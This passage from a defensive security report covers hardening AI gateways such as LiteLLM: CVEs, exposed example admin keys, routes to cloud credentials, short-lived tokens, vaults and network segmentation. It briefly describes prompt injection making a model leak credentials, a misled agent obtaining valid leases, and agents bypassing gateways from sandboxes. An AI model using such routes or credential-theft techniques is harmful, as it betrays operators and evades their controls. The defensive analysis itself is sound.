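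These flaws weaken one of the main arguments for a gateway, that applications and employees never receive the real provider keys. Those keys are protected only while the gateway's code keeps ordinary users separate from administrators. STAR Labs also started its attack chains from an ordinary user's key, after confirming with the contest's organisers that this was acceptable. An operator should therefore treat every holder of a virtual key as a possible route to everything the gateway can access, and remove unused keys.

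Credentials can leak without an attack. LiteLLM's *Guardrail logging secret exposure incident* describes a bug in how the gateway recorded the results of guardrails, the filters that inspect prompts and responses. Under some configurations, the gateway wrote credentials in plaintext to spending logs and to data sent to monitoring systems, where anyone with access could read them. The map of a gateway's reach should include where it sends its logs and who can read them.

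### The example key and the route to the cloud

LiteLLM's setup guide uses sk-1234 as an example of a master key, the gateway's administrator credential. Wiz tested 3,074 gateways on the public internet and found that 294 accepted it. Wiz published the result in September, but The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) explains that the scan dates from February. On 191 of the 294, nobody had set a master key, so the gateway would have accepted any key. The other 103 still used the example key.

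No reliable newer figure exists. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 apparent gateways, but Wiz believes most were decoys or test systems. The February result covers only gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Internal gateways may have better keys, or worse ones because some operators take less care with systems they consider hidden.

An administrator can read every provider key stored on a LiteLLM server, and Wiz showed that the same access can lead to the company's cloud account. LiteLLM lets administrators create a route that forwards requests to any address, and it did not block the local address that issues the machine's own cloud credentials. In Wiz's tests, the gateway fetched those credentials and returned them. Amazon's hardened version of the credential service did not stop this, because the gateway could also forward the extra headers that version requires.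 The Hacker News found no reports of this attack on a real deployment.

What an intruder could then reach depends on the permissions of the gateway's machine. If the machine is only allowed to call a few AI models, the intruder can do little with the stolen credentials beyond running up a bill. If an engineer gave it broad permissions to get a project working, the intruder might be able to access storage, databases or other machines.

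Wiz and LiteLLM disagree about how serious this is. LiteLLM's threat model treats administrators as trusted, so the forwarding feature has no CVE and no fix, and its security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key. They also disagree about CVE-2026-59821, which let an administrator run code with full privileges inside the gateway's container by registering a custom guardrail. Wiz emphasises the code execution, while LiteLLM scores the flaw at 2.1 out of 10 in its advisory because the attacker must already have a highly privileged account.

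LiteLLM's position is reasonable for a gateway with two named administrators and a long random key, but much less so for the 294 gateways in Wiz's scan, where anyone on the internet could act as administrator. Before version 1.82.0, released in February, a gateway without a master key gave every caller administrator rights. As of 9 September, the setup guide still used the example key, with a comment that operators should replace it before any real use. Expert Insights notes that the MCP login flaw does not by itself give attackers the administrator rights needed for CVE-2026-59821, so an operator with a strong master key was considerably better protected. Replacing the example key takes a few minutes and requires no upgrade.

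### The machine underneath

An attacker can take over a gateway without knowing anything about AI software. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, a republished report by the security company Darktrace, describes a compromised gateway connected to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The machine was named "LiteLLM-Proxy". Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that it downloaded a common mining program, and that Darktrace then saw it repeatedly contacting cryptocurrency-mining servers on 12 June.

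ThreatCluster's *Cryptomining Attack Exploits AI Gateway Vulnerabilities in AWS* (2026) says the attackers got in by guessing passwords for SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely. Despite the title, they would not have needed any flaw in LiteLLM itself, so closing the SSH port to the internet would have kept them out, but patching LiteLLM would not have. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) notes that the machine also had cloud permissions to use Bedrock, which made it much more valuable than its processing power alone.

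Other attackers know they have found an AI gateway. On Wiz's decoys, some used the example key to ask the model behind the gateway for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model at the victim's expense or move on.

Attackers now use AI agents for some of this searching. In November, Amazon reported a campaign in which attackers used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for automated security testing, to search the internet for LiteLLM gateways and installations of Dify, a platform for building AI applications. They were after API keys, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Amazon's evidence comes from its own network of decoys, so it shows what the attackers attempted but not how many real gateways they stole keys from. It suggests that operators shouldn't assume an exposed gateway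 will go unnoticed.

The table matches each way in with the controls most likely to have prevented it or limited the damage.

| Way in | What the attacker needed | Access gained | Controls that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned packages, March and October | Stolen access to LiteLLM's publishing or source code | Secrets on machines that ran the malware | Pinned versions; fewer secrets on each machine; prompt revocation |
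| SQL injection, CVE-2026-42208 | A network route to the gateway | The gateway's database | Limits on who can reach the gateway; fast patching |
| MCP login bypass, CVE-2026-59822 | A network route to the gateway | Tools open to all users | Authorisation for each tool; fast patching |
| Command execution, CVE-2026-42271 with CVE-2026-48710 | A network route to the gateway | The gateway's process and every key it can use | A restricted management interface; an egress allowlist; fast patching |
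| Redirected model calls, CVE-2026-84377 | Any user's login | Provider keys; requests to internal services | Keys bound to provider addresses; an egress allowlist |
| Faulty role checks, including CVE-2026-35029 | An ordinary or read-only account | Administrator functions | A separate management interface; removal of unused accounts; fast patching |
| Example or missing master key | A network route to the gateway | Provider keys and, in tests, cloud credentials | A strong master key; narrow cloud permissions |
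| Guessed SSH password | An SSH port open to the internet | The gateway's machine and its cloud permissions | No public SSH access; narrow cloud permissions |

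## Replacing standing keys with narrow, short-lived credentials

Most of the attackers who broke into LiteLLM gateways wanted standing credentials, which stay valid for a long time whether or not a task needs them. A thief can easily copy such a key and use it from anywhere for months. To replace these keys, an operator gives each program its own identity, exchanges the user's token for a narrower one at each hop, and ties the new token to its holder. Any remaining long-lived keys go into a vault that makes the calls itself. The operator should start with the keys that add most to the gateway's reach and revoke each old key as soon as its replacement works, because a forgotten key can still let an attacker in, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

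### An identity for each workload

A gateway must prove its identity before an issuer can safely give it a short-lived token. If the proof is a password in a configuration file, the operator has only replaced one standing credential with another. Workload identity removes that password by relying on the platform that launched the gateway to confirm its identity.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed standard for workload identity. It gives each program an identifier containing the organisation's trust domain and a path. When the program starts, a separate component checks facts that the program can't easily fake, such as which software image the platform launched and under which account. If these facts match the policy, the program receives a private key and a short-lived certificate. The system automatically replaces both before the certificate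 expires. The large cloud platforms offer similar identities for the programs they host.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. Each agent has exactly one identifier and credentials with an explicit expiry time. The language model must never have access to those credentials, because prompt injection could get it to disclose them. The paper calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they work for anyone who has them, don't identify the user and are hard to replace. The proposal is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. An IETF working group has adopted the work, and a successor document had replaced the draft by September 2026, so details may change.

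Current practice is well behind these recommendations. IAMDevBox (2026), a blog on identity systems, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. OAuth was more common in the study of live remote servers, perhaps partly because many open-source servers run locally and don't need it.

An attacker who can run commands inside the gateway's process can also use the gateway's workload identity. Operators can limit the damage by running each tool integration as a separate program with its own identity. An intruder in the mail integration then couldn't request tokens as the billing integration.

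### One token before and after exchange

Suppose that when the employee asks which invoices are overdue, the application now sends the gateway an OAuth token. The gateway passes this token to the company's authorisation server, proves its own identity and asks for a token to use at the billing system. The server checks its policy and issues one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines this procedure. In this invented example, the two tokens might contain the following fields.

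| Field | Meaning | Token sent to the gateway | Token sent to the billing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss | Issuer | Company authorisation server | Company authorisation server |
| sub | Person the request is for | Employee 4127 | Employee 4127 |
| aud | Service that may accept the token | AI gateway | Billing system |
| scope | Permitted actions | Read invoices, write tickets, read mail | Read invoices |
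| exp | Expiry | One hour after issue | 15 minutes after issue |
| act | Program acting for that person | Absent | AI gateway |
| cnf | Key the sender must hold | Application's key | Gateway's key |

The billing system can now apply employee 4127's own permissions and record that the gateway made the call. This prevents the confused deputy problem for ordinary requests, since the gateway no longer has a key that gives access to everyone's invoices.

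Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. They also allow impersonation, in which the new token has no act field and the billing system can't distinguish the gateway from the employee. Delegation suits an intermediary better because investigators need to know which requests came through it. The token can list every program a request passes through, but the current one is the only program the receiving service may consider when deciding whether to allow the request.

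Token exchange narrows a token only if the issuer's policy requires it. In the standard's example of delegation, the new token has the same scope as the old one and expires 59 minutes after it. A client can also request several scopes at several services, and the resulting token would carry every scope at every service. A gateway should therefore request a token for one service at a time, and the issuer should refuse broader requests.

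*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707; Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) lets a client specify the intended service in an OAuth request. MCP clients must include this information even when the authorisation server doesn't support it, and a server that ignores it could issue a token that works more widely than the client intended. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the server's reply state which service the token is for. Meanwhile, an operator can test for overly broad tokens by presenting a billing token to the mail system, which should reject it.

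The problem can recur inside the billing system if it consists of many small services that pass the token among themselves. An attacker who finds the token in a log or crash report could use it to start a different transaction. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the original token on arrival for a transaction token, which is bound to details such as the payment amount and doesn't work if someone changes them.

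### Why MCP forbids passing tokens through

The gateway is not allowed to forward the employee's original token to the billing system, although that would be simpler. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification dated 28 July, keeps MCP's ban on forwarding tokens this way. The rule covers MCP gateways because, as OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) notes, they act as servers to agents and clients to other servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server calling another service needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

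Forwarding works only if the gateway and the billing system both accept the same token, so an attacker who compromises either one can use the token at the other. The employee's application could also take the token directly to the billing system and bypass the gateway's rate limits, checks and logs. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives two more reasons not to forward tokens. The gateway may be unable to tell its callers apart because it can't read a token that another service issued. If it forwards tokens without checking them, a thief with a stolen token can use the gateway as a proxy to extract data.

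The rule has been hard to follow. The developer peteski22 (2025) objected in *MCP's Identity Crisis* that the June 2025 specification banned token forwarding without giving servers a standard way to authenticate to the services behind them, and that even official implementations couldn't comply. The objection still partly holds. The 2026 specification allows the server to act as an OAuth client to those services, but it doesn't list token exchange among its standards, so developers have to choose and build the mechanism themselves.

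GitLab's *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an issue report about one software project, shows the choice a developer then faces. The project forwarded users' tokens, and the report proposed keeping that as an option alongside two modes that comply with MCP. The simpler mode uses a service account and loses the user's identity. The other makes the server a full OAuth client, which the report describes as complex. An operator who picks the service account satisfies the specification but reintroduces the confused deputy problem, so an auditor should ask which credential replaced the forwarded token.

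Companies can avoid some of this work with an MCP extension that lets them use their identity provider, the system that handles employee logins, to control which MCP servers employees' applications may use. Model Context Protocol's *Enable Enterprise IdP Policy Controls* explains that employees then don't have to authorise each service separately. The OpenID Foundation included the extension in its July 2026 interoperability tests.

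Scopes can still widen during a long session. When an MCP client lacks a permission, the server rejects the call and lists the scopes the call needs. The client then requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it had requested before. An agent that started the day with permission to read one folder may end it with a token covering every task it has done. Starting each task with a new authorisation would prevent this build-up, but users would see more consent screens.

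### Tying the token to its holder

Anyone who steals a 15-minute bearer token can use it until it expires. Using a sender-constrained token also requires a private key, and OAuth has two standard ways to bind a token to a key.

The first is mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. Under RFC 8705, the issuer puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the token, and the receiving service checks that the connection uses the same certificate. This works well when a gateway connects directly to an internal service. It is much less reliable through a proxy or load balancer, because these devices often end the encrypted connection and open a new one, as Kasselman and colleagues point out. The service would then see the proxy's certificate instead of the client's.

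The second is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues define in RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The client creates a key pair and signs a short statement when it asks for a token. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the issuer then puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token's cnf field. For each later call, the client signs a new statement covering the request's method and address. The signature travels inside the request, so it still works through a proxy that forwards it unchanged. A thief who intercepts both the token and a signed statement may still be able to repeat that one request, so the receiving service should reject old or repeated statements.

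Sender constraints would have made the stolen Drift tokens useless to anyone without the matching private keys. But they help little if the keys are in the same database as the tokens. Secure hardware can prevent an intruder from copying the keys, although an intruder who controls the gateway can still use the hardware to sign requests until the operator locks them out.

Operators can't assume that tools support either method. The MCP authorisation specification requires clients to present tokens in the standard bearer format and lists neither DPoP nor RFC 8705 among the standards it builds on. Operators can start with internal services, where the same organisation controls both the client and the server.

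### Keys that have to stay

Some services accept only a static key, and some offer only keys with access to the whole account. The operator can still keep such a key out of the gateway. In a vault-mediated call, the gateway passes the request to a separate component, which adds the key and sends the request to the service. An ordinary secret store returns the key to the gateway, where attackers can read it from memory, as they did on Wiz's decoys.

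Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues at Corvic AI (2026) tested their company's commercial version of this design in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Code written for an agent runs in an isolated environment and receives only the name of a connector, such as the one for GitHub. The vault adds the key outside that environment, and only to requests for the address registered for that connector. A gateway that applied the same rule to its provider keys would not have leaked them through CVE-2026-84377.

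On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments with 16 checks from inside the isolated environment, and all 16 had the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code had no credential. The researchers found no key in the environment's 20 variables or in 12 common storage locations. Three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive got no key, and OpenAI's interface rejected a request for lack of authentication. The code also couldn't reach the local addresses that issue cloud credentials.

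A second connector, for the economic data service FRED, failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the request URL. The researchers counted this as a configuration failure with a safe outcome, since no key leaked. In daily use, though, an engineer under pressure might fix it by pasting the key into the code.

These results support only the claim that this vault kept two keys away from the code in the tested situations. The tests didn't cover redirects to other addresses, theft during token renewal, a compromised destination or how the vault stores its keys. The vendor designed the 16 checks, and independent attackers would be a harder test.

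The vault also doesn't narrow what a key permits. On the researchers' own scale of up to 25, the vault lowers the risk of a pasted secret from 25 to 4 but the risk of an overprivileged connector only from 20 to 15. An intruder in the gateway can't copy the key but can still use the vault to delete every record the key can delete. For a service with only broad keys, the operator can make the vault enforce limits that the service doesn't offer, such as allowing requests that read invoices and rejecting all others. The operator must also run the vault on a different machine from the gateway, with different administrators, or one intrusion may compromise both.

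### Leases for a single tool call

Even a narrow token doesn't prove which program is running at the other end. After a tool server passes the checks, its operator might roll it back to a vulnerable version or route calls through an undisclosed third party. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a capability lease, a short-lived permission for one bounded call to one program in a known state.

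Before a risky call, a verifier checks evidence of what the tool server is running, which can include attestation, a hardware-signed statement about the program running on it. An issuer combines the result with the user's OAuth authorisation to create the lease, a short-lived credential. The lease specifies the tool, the operation, the object, the permitted range of parameters, the caller's key, the expected program and any other services that program may call. A gate in front of the tool checks all of this immediately before the tool runs. Low-risk reads can still use ordinary OAuth.

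Ding and colleagues compared five designs on four kinds of harmless task and six kinds of attack, repeating each ten times. Every design let all the harmless tasks through.

| Design | Attacks blocked | Time within which 95% of normal calls finished |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Program checked once, at connection | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Rules on tool, parameters and order of calls | 83% | 11.06 ms |
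| Short-lived lease without a program check | 67% | 11.57 ms |
| Full lease | 100% | 15.34 ms |

The third row may be the most useful to an operator because it shows that ordinary rules at the tool blocked five of the six kinds of attack without attestation. The full lease also blocked the sixth, which changed the meaning of a streamed request partway through. These attacks mostly misused a tool, but a separate experiment tested the program check more directly. The full design blocked all 190 attacks there. Without the program check, it blocked 84%, missing attacks that used compromised or substituted programs. Without proof of the caller's key, it blocked 89%, missing replayed tokens and leases copied to other clients.

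The gate blocked every attempt to change the program between the check and the call when it accepted only evidence less than 50 milliseconds old. It blocked 60% of attempts when the limit was half a second and none when it was five seconds. The exact figures depend on the delays built into the test, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a check made when the connection opened.

The prototype is far from a product. Ding and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves and, in the main tests, simulated both the program evidence and the proof of the caller's key. The design assumes that nobody has compromised the verifier, the issuer or the gate. It also doesn't address prompt injection, so a misled agent could obtain a valid lease for a harmful call.

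### Ninety days against fifteen minutes

If a company changes its billing key every 90 days and a thief copies the key from a log at a random moment, the key will work for another 45 days on average. A 15-minute token stolen the same way would work for another seven and a half minutes on average, which is often less time than the thief needs to find it in the log.

The advantage is smaller when an intruder controls the gateway. Suppose the intruder breaks in ten days after the last key change and the operator removes them two days later.

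| What happens | Access with a 90-day key | Access with 15-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The operator removes the intruder but doesn't change the key | 80 days | 2 days and up to 15 minutes |
| The operator removes the intruder and revokes the key at once | 2 days | 2 days and up to 15 minutes |
| Nobody notices the intruder | Indefinite, since they can copy each new key | Indefinite, since they can request new tokens |

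The key has a slight advantage in the second row because many services check a token's signature and expiry without contacting the issuer, so a token can keep working after the operator cancels it. A service that checks each token with the issuer can reject a cancelled one sooner, but it then depends on the issuer for every call. In practice, operators often don't know which keys an intruder copied. The first row covers that case, and short-lived tokens protect operators there.

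During those two days, the intruder could obtain 192 tokens in succession for a single service. Shortening the tokens' lifetime to five minutes would only make the intruder request them three times as often, and the issuer would keep granting them because it would be receiving ordinary requests from a genuine gateway.

### Limits on the issuer

The issuer therefore needs rules that still hold when the gateway is hostile. It should require the gateway to authenticate for every exchange, since Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. It should list the services and scopes each gateway may request, leaving out actions that none of the gateway's tools perform. A user's token can also contain a may_act field identifying the program allowed to act for that user. The issuer should never let a new token outlive the one it replaces, although the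 new token in the standard's example does.

Requiring a current token from the user greatly reduces a gateway's reach. If 40 of the invented company's 800 employees use the gateway in a given hour, an intruder during that hour can act only for those 40, whereas a shared service account would let the intruder act for all 800 immediately. The protection weakens as more employees log in, and after two working days the intruder may have seen tokens from most of them. Token exchange also doesn't normally invalidate the original token, so the intruder can exchange one employee's token for access to all six services until it expires.

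Capping the number of exchanges helps less than limiting what the tokens permit. With six services and 15-minute tokens that the gateway reuses until they expire, each employee needs at most 24 exchanges an hour. An issuer could reject anything above that, but a patient intruder also needs no more than 24. To limit what the tokens permit, the issuer could, for example, refuse a token for deleting repositories unless the employee has just approved the deletion on a separate device.

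Refresh tokens can undo much of the benefit of short-lived credentials. A gateway that works overnight may need one to get new access tokens after the user has gone home. If it stores the refresh token beside the 15-minute access token, a thief who copies the database gets what is in effect a standing credential. MCP requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens on each use for public clients, meaning applications that can't keep a secret. A gateway on a company server usually isn't a public client, so the operator has to check whether the issuer replaces its refresh tokens too. The issuer should also require the gateway's own credential at each renewal, and the operator should store that credential separately from the tokens. DPoP can also bind refresh tokens to a key. The gateway needs no refresh token for most daytime requests, and Jones and colleagues expect that a token exchange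 typically won't produce one.

Moving authority from the gateway to an issuer or vault also gives attackers a new target. Kenney and colleagues cite a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 June 2024, the company reported unauthorised access to secrets stored for its users' hosted applications and told affected users to replace them. The disclosure doesn't establish that the attackers took every secret. A stolen signing key could be worse than stolen tokens, because a thief could use it to create valid tokens for any user of any service that trusts the issuer.

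The trade is still usually worth making. An issuer handles short, structured requests, whereas an AI gateway reads untrusted text, runs tool integrations and changes every few days, so the issuer should be easier to secure. Its operator can keep the signing key in hardware that won't release it and give the issuer separate administrators. Using several issuers instead of one would also limit the damage from a failure. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an author at Anthropic, proposes that platforms hosting many agents use a separate issuer for each customer. If each issuer has its own signing key, a thief who steals one key can't create tokens for other customers' agents.

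## Segmenting the network around a gateway

Even if credentials are short-lived, an intruder inside the gateway can try every machine the gateway can reach and send the results anywhere the gateway can send data. Network rules can close most of those paths, but they can't separate two jobs running in the same process, so the operator first has to split the gateway into parts.

### Separating the gateway's duties

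A gateway carries requests, lets administrators change its settings, stores keys, decides which requests to allow and records what happened. If one process does all of this, an intruder in that process can do all of it too.

If each job runs on its own machine under its own account, an intruder in the request path could still read passing prompts and make calls with the gateway's authority, but couldn't create administrators, copy the whole key store, rewrite the policy or erase the logs. The log store needs particular care because it may contain months of prompts. The gateway should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete them.

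*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway built from separate parts at the payments company PayPal. It serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day. A proxy carries the traffic, while a control service authenticates callers, obtains provider keys and evaluates policy. Administrators edit the rules in another system, which publishes numbered versions for the gateway to enforce. A metrics service receives a copy of the traffic. In a benchmark with a simulated provider, the core request path added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request, so separating these parts need not make a gateway slow.

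PayPal's engineers drew these boundaries mainly for speed, and an operator who cares most about containment would change some of them. The control service both decides whether to allow requests and obtains the keys, so an intruder there would gain both powers. A vault that makes the calls itself would separate them. PayPal's gateway rejects requests when the control service fails but keeps working when the metrics service fails, which is sensible for ordinary model calls. For irreversible actions, an operator may prefer to refuse anything the system can't log, so that an intruder can't hide their actions by crashing the logger.

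Separation of duties fails if a single credential can turn it off. LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier in the week of the October attack, the project had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish a version. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the attacker had the organisation owner's token and had used it to steal tokens from two engineers. The attacker tried to get a malicious change to the release system approved, but failed because approvals for such changes were tightly restricted. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

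The stricter approval rule might not have protected LiteLLM, since Wang acknowledges that the owner's token could also have removed the rule. The tool that held this token only needed permission to propose code changes. An auditor should therefore ask who can change the approval rules as well as who can approve. Separation can also slow the response to an emergency. LiteLLM froze the malicious release on PyPI by 13:23 UTC, but its Docker images stayed available for almost another hour while staff woke the people who could remove them.

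### One gateway or several

Security engineers disagree about how much traffic should pass through a single gateway. Sasidharan and colleagues argue for one governed entry point, where an operator can revoke keys and link each call to the person who authorised it. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* adds that a compromised agent can't bypass controls that the infrastructure enforces outside the agent's code.

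That argument holds only if the agent has no other route to the model or tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a gateway can enforce policy only on calls it can observe, which excludes whatever an agent does inside a sandbox for running code. If the sandbox has its own internet connection, the agent can bypass the gateway.

The case against a single gateway is that it concentrates risk. Microsoft (2026) advises treating AI gateways as "Tier-0" secrets stores, a category for systems whose compromise can expose everything else. An outage can also stop everyone's work at once. PayPal reports 99.999% availability for its gateway, or about five minutes of downtime a year, but it took precautions that a small team might skip. The gateway keeps the last working policy if an update fails to load, and administrators test new spending limits before enforcing them.

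After the invented company with 800 users changed the pasted password and removed the unused deletion permission, a takeover of its gateway scored 133 points. Suppose the company now splits that gateway into three, each with separate service accounts. The first covers billing, customer records and the data warehouse (57 points), the second covers mail, source code and support tickets (60), and the third covers the model providers (16). The worst takeover of a single gateway now scores 60, less than half the score before the split.

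The expected loss hasn't changed, however. A single gateway with a 5% chance of compromise in a year has an expected loss of 5% of 133, or 6.65 points. Three gateways with the same 5% chance each also have a combined expected loss of 6.65. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 5% to about 14%. If they all run the same software with the same flaw, an attacker may compromise all three within hours.

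The company gains more by treating the gateways differently. It could let only the finance and sales teams' applications reach the first gateway, and install new features there last. If this cut that gateway's annual risk to 1%, the total expected loss would fall to 4.37. Splitting by sensitivity makes this possible. Splitting by team limits how many employees' tokens each gateway handles, but achieves little if every team's gateway uses the same account for the company's mail.

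Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose a compromise in which a central control plane writes the policy and a sidecar, a small program beside each agent, enforces it on everything the agent sends. The sidecar can allow a message, redact it, deny it or ask the user. An intruder who takes over one sidecar controls only that agent's traffic, but an intruder in the control plane could still rewrite the rules for every agent.

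The idea comes from Ethane, a network design in which a central controller sets the policy and simple switches enforce it. Tran and colleagues also respond to an old principle of network design, that a function belongs at the endpoints if only they can perform it completely. They place the check outside the agent because an agent that an attacker can manipulate can't reliably block its own leaks. They present a reference design and don't report testing it against attacks.

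Several gateways may still have a common weakness if they or their tools share a host. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that a single network hosted 85.5% of the remote MCP servers in the study. An outage or hijacked route on that network could cut off most of these servers at once, no matter how many gateways a company runs.

For a company of this size, two or three gateways split by sensitivity, with central policy and logs, seem a reasonable choice. A team of five would probably be safer running one gateway and patching it promptly than running three and falling behind on patches.

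### The rules in order

The first rule is to deny every connection, in both directions, unless another rule allows it. Many networks restrict only incoming traffic, which leaves an intruder free to download tools and upload data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default among the company's recent security changes. Kubernetes accepts such rules even if nothing enforces them, so an operator should check that the cluster's network software does.

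The next rule admits callers by identity. A component in front of the gateway requires each calling program to present a certificate and closes the connection if the program can't. This check would have stopped an attacker without a certificate from exploiting the LiteLLM flaws that required only a network route to the gateway, but not an attacker who had taken over a registered application.

Only machines on an administrative network should be able to reach the management interface, so that a stolen administrator key can't be used from an ordinary laptop. Microsoft recommends restricting management ports and never exposing them directly to the internet. Some products serve ordinary requests and administration on the same port, so a proxy in front of the gateway has to block the administrative URLs for machines outside the administrative network.

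The egress allowlist should name exact services, since an entry for every address at a large cloud provider would also cover storage that an attacker rents there. Microsoft advises blocking connections to bare IP addresses and unusual ports, and sending the remaining traffic through a firewall or proxy that filters by domain name. In the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the malware contacted an IP address on port 81. It also used a service that gives any IP address an ordinary-looking domain name, which helped it evade checks on a site's reputation.

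The allowlist also needs controlled DNS, the system that turns names into addresses. An intruder can encode a stolen key in a name under a domain they own and look it up through the company's DNS server. That server forwards the query to the intruder's server, so the key leaves the company even though the gateway never connects to the intruder. The gateway should use a DNS server that resolves only names on the allowlist and logs every other request.

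Another rule removes the route to the cloud metadata service, which issues a machine's cloud credentials from a local address. Ordinary cloud firewalls may not filter this traffic because it never leaves the host, so the block often belongs in the machine or cluster settings. Some platforms also deliver workload identities through this address. An operator who depends on them has to keep the route and give the gateway's identity as few permissions as possible.

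By default, Kubernetes gives every program a token for the cluster's control interface. A gateway that only forwards requests doesn't need this token, and the operator can turn it off. If a program does need one, the token should not let it read other programs' secrets or start new programs.

Finally, each tool server gets its own segment, where it accepts connections only from the gateway and can reach only the service it was built for. This matters most when the operator can't inspect a server's code. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* couldn't actively scan 82.9% of the reachable servers in its data because they required authentication, and a login requirement doesn't show whether the tools behind it are safe. The operator must also keep the container system's control interface out of every segment, because an intruder who reaches it can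 bypass the network rules between containers, as in the Kestra case.

For the invented company, the rules for one gateway might look like this:

| Rule | From | To | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registered applications | Gateway's request port | Allow after checking the certificate |
| 2 | Administrative network | Management interface | Allow named administrators |
| 3 | Gateway | Its database, key store, policy service and log store | Allow one port each |
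| 4 | Gateway | Named model providers | Allow through the filtering proxy |
| 5 | Gateway | Each tool server | Allow |
| 6 | Each tool server | The one service it needs | Allow through the filtering proxy |
| 7 | Gateway and tool servers | Company DNS server | Allow for listed names only |
| 8 | Gateway and tool servers | Cloud metadata service and Kubernetes control interface | Deny |
| 9 | Anything else | Anything else | Deny and log |

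If a vault makes the model calls, rule 4 applies to the vault and the gateway needs no route to the internet at all.

### The March malware against these rules

StepSecurity, which sells protection for automated build systems, decoded the malware in the March 2026 LiteLLM packages and ran it in a controlled environment. Within seconds, the malware contacted the metadata service and the attackers' upload address. The monitoring tool was set to record connections without blocking them. The table compares each step in that analysis with the rules above.

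| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start running with Python or the gateway | Not blocked | The code arrived inside a trusted package |
| Read environment variables, files and command history | Not blocked | This needs no network connection |
| Fetch the machine's cloud credentials | Blocked | Rule 8 |
| Copy secrets from Amazon's secret stores | Usually blocked | Rule 9, unless rule 3 allows that store |
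| Read the Kubernetes cluster's secrets | Blocked | Rule 8, and the gateway has no token |
| Start a privileged program on every machine in the cluster | Blocked | Rule 8, and the gateway has no token |
| Upload the collected data | Blocked | Rule 9 |
| Install a back door on the gateway's machine | Not blocked | This needs no network connection |
| Fetch new programs through the back door | Blocked | Rule 9 |

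The fourth row shows a tension between two sensible controls. An operator who follows Microsoft's advice to keep provider keys in a managed secret store has to give the gateway a route to that store. If the store is Amazon's, the malware could use the same route, and only the permissions on the gateway's identity would limit which secrets it could copy. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*, an official advisory on the packages, also describes the attempts to retrieve secrets from Amazon's store.

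Under these rules, the malware would probably have collected the gateway's local secrets but had no way to send them out. The operator should still replace those secrets, because a log of blocked uploads doesn't prove that every upload failed. The bug that made the malware launch endless copies of itself could also have brought the gateway down.

The rules protect only the gateway and its tool servers, but the malware ran wherever a developer or build server installed the package. A build server needs access to a package source and often holds credentials for publishing software. It should have its own short allowlist, which would also have stopped the upload.

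The October malware is a harder test because it used GitHub, which many companies allow connections to. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) describes a back door that fetched a list of domains from GitHub every hour, then downloaded code from those domains. The first request might have succeeded, but the second would have failed unless one of the listed domains was also on the allowlist. If the attackers had stored the code itself on GitHub, an allowlist with GitHub's file-hosting address would have let it through. Under rule 6, only the GitHub tool server can reach GitHub, so the gateway couldn't even have fetched the list.

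The entry also shows why an operator shouldn't rely on scanning packages instead. It includes an analysis of the same October release by Amazon Inspector, a scanning service, which found no code for stealing secrets or opening a back door.

### Agyn's identity-based network

Address rules are difficult to write for agents because an agent may exist for only a few minutes. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that bases the rules on identity instead. The platform starts a separate copy of an agent for each user and task, and gives each copy a certificate at startup for an overlay network, a virtual network that runs on top of the ordinary one.

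When an agent calls a service inside the platform, both ends check certificates before any application code runs. Policies allow each agent to reach only the services it needs, and the overlay blocks everything else. The platform's gateway passes the agent's identity along with the request, so each service behind it can identify the agent. A second layer of permissions determines who may configure an agent or take part in its conversations.

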